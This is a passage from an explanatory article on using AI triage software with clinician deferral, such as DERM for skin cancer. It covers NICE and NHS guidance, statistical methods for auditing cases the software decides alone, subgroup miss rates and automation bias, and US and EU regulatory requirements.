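A clinician can check the discharges, but this uses up much of the time saved. In a study at two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40–50% of the discharges DERM proposed. At that rate, about 120 to 150 of the 297 discharged patients in the table would return to the urgent pathway, nearly all without cancer. NICE's advisers estimated that such a review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would find roughly one more cancer among the 750 eligible patients.

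#### NICE's current position

In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for use in the NHS for three years while the company collects more evidence. The current recommendations require regular monitoring, and a clinician must review patients with black or brown skin. After the three years, NICE will decide whether the NHS should adopt DERM routinely, but it can withdraw the guidance earlier if the company does not produce the evidence. NICE last reviewed the page in March 2026, when it updated the evidence plan but kept the conditional recommendation.

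NHS England advises new sites to consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, and to let it work alone once staff are confident using it. This order is sensible because early problems may come from the photography or patient selection. NHS England also recommends getting each patient's consent before using DERM.

### Why these tasks suit deferral

Mammography and skin-lesion triage both involve a narrow decision about whether a patient needs further investigation for one kind of disease. The image contains much of the information needed to make it. In the skin service, a GP has already examined the patient and decided that the lesion might be cancer, so the software is not used on people with unrelated complaints.

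Deferral is also fairly safe in these services, because a mammogram can usually wait for a second radiologist and a photograph for a dermatologist. A biopsy or a cancer registry later shows whether the first decision was right.

Breathless patients lack these advantages. They may have several conditions or one that isn't on the system's list, and an hour's wait can be dangerous. The final diagnosis is often disputed, so the hospital may never learn whether the system was right. A hospital could still use deferral for these patients, but it should expect lower coverage and results that are harder to check.

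Even in the skin service, patients may still need care after DERM rules out cancer. Clinical experts told NICE that people with non-cancerous conditions might move from the urgent queue to the routine one without a diagnosis or treatment. A patient with painful psoriasis, for example, would then wait longer for help even though DERM had correctly ruled out cancer.

### Checking the cases the system keeps

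Clinicians will find some of the model's mistakes in the cases it defers, because they examine those patients, but the cases it decides alone may get no further review. A hospital therefore has to search those cases deliberately for missed diagnoses. It should budget for this before launch, since the reviews will use some of the clinical time that the model saves.

#### Random review

The most direct check is to select some of these cases at random and have a clinician reassess them without knowing what the software decided. Mixing in some deferred cases helps, because a reviewer who knows that every patient was cleared may expect to find nothing.

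As in the test on pulmonary embolisms, finding no misses does not prove that there are none. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below applies it to a system that decides 20,000 cases a year alone.

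| Cases reviewed, no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Possible misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

A review of 300 cases that finds no misses is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%, or 200 missed patients a year. If the reviewers find one miss, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The rule also depends on reviewers recognising every miss. If they recognise only 80%, the limit after a review that finds no misses is about 1.25%.

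The miss rate here is the share of all cleared patients who have the disease, so when the disease is rare, a low rate is weak evidence that the system detects it. If 1% of patients have it, a system that cleared everybody would still have a 5% chance of passing a review of 300 cases.

In the DERM example, about one discharged patient in 220 had cancer. A review of 300 discharged patients would have roughly a one in four chance of finding no cancer. The hospital would have to review about 660 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

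The team should also decide in advance when to suspend the system. Suppose the team will accept a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, 300 reviewed cases would contain three misses on average, and would contain seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven misses would be a good reason to suspend the system and investigate, although a single miss may reveal a fault serious enough to suspend it sooner.

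#### Follow-up for later diagnoses

The hospital can also check whether patients the system cleared later received a different diagnosis. For breathless patients, it could look for return visits, admissions and deaths within 30 days. For skin lesions, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests using data from England's national cancer registry.

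Follow-up is better at detecting rare misses because it can cover every patient instead of a sample, but it can be slow. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and completed its two-year follow-up in 2025. A faulty software update could affect thousands of people in that time, so the hospital also needs random reviews, which can find a problem within weeks.

A later diagnosis is not always a miss, because the disease may have developed after the first assessment. In MASAI, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer when two radiologists read the mammograms without AI. The hospital needs a similar baseline, such as its rate of later diagnoses before it introduced the software. Its count will also leave out patients who moved away, went to another hospital or recovered without anybody finding the cause.

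#### Deferral rates by group

The team should compare how often the system defers across patient age, sex, skin type and site. A high rate in one group may mean those patients wait longer for a decision. A low rate can be more worrying, because the model may be confidently wrong about a group that had few examples in its training data. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Patients | Deferred | Kept by the system | Missed among those kept |
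|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 2,700 (30%) | 6,300 | 32 (0.5%) |
| B | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 950 | 38 (4%) |

Group B gets faster decisions and fewer deferrals, but its patients are eight times as likely to be missed. Deferral rates alone would make the service look better for Group B.

A random sample of 300 kept cases would include only about 39 from group B. If none of those 39 were misses, the group's true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. The hospital should therefore review extra cases from small groups and reweight the results, as with test data. It can do the same for cases just outside the deferral range. These extra samples cover only the groups the team has named, so the purely random sample also has to continue in case there is a hidden subgroup.

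The clinicians who work with the software also need monitoring. NICE suggests that the company track how often clinicians disagree with DERM, since a falling rate could be a sign of automation bias. It could also mean that the software or the photographs have improved. Asking clinicians to record their view before they see the output in a random few per cent of cases would help distinguish between these explanations.

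### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, depending on what the software is intended to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its latest interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that reads chest X-rays is a device.

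The law also requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A system that decides cases without a clinician cannot meet this condition. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that offers clinicians a differential diagnosis can qualify for the exclusion, but software that predicts an imminent event cannot.

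Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that, under 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", and several options are usually reasonable for look-alike conditions, so a developer should not assume that this relaxation applies.

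The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays these duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

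In the meantime, EU medical device law requires manufacturers to state a product's intended purpose. A hospital should check that this statement covers its patients and specifies whether the software may act without a clinician. DERM's authorisation, for example, allows it to work alone or with a clinician's review, but only for adults.
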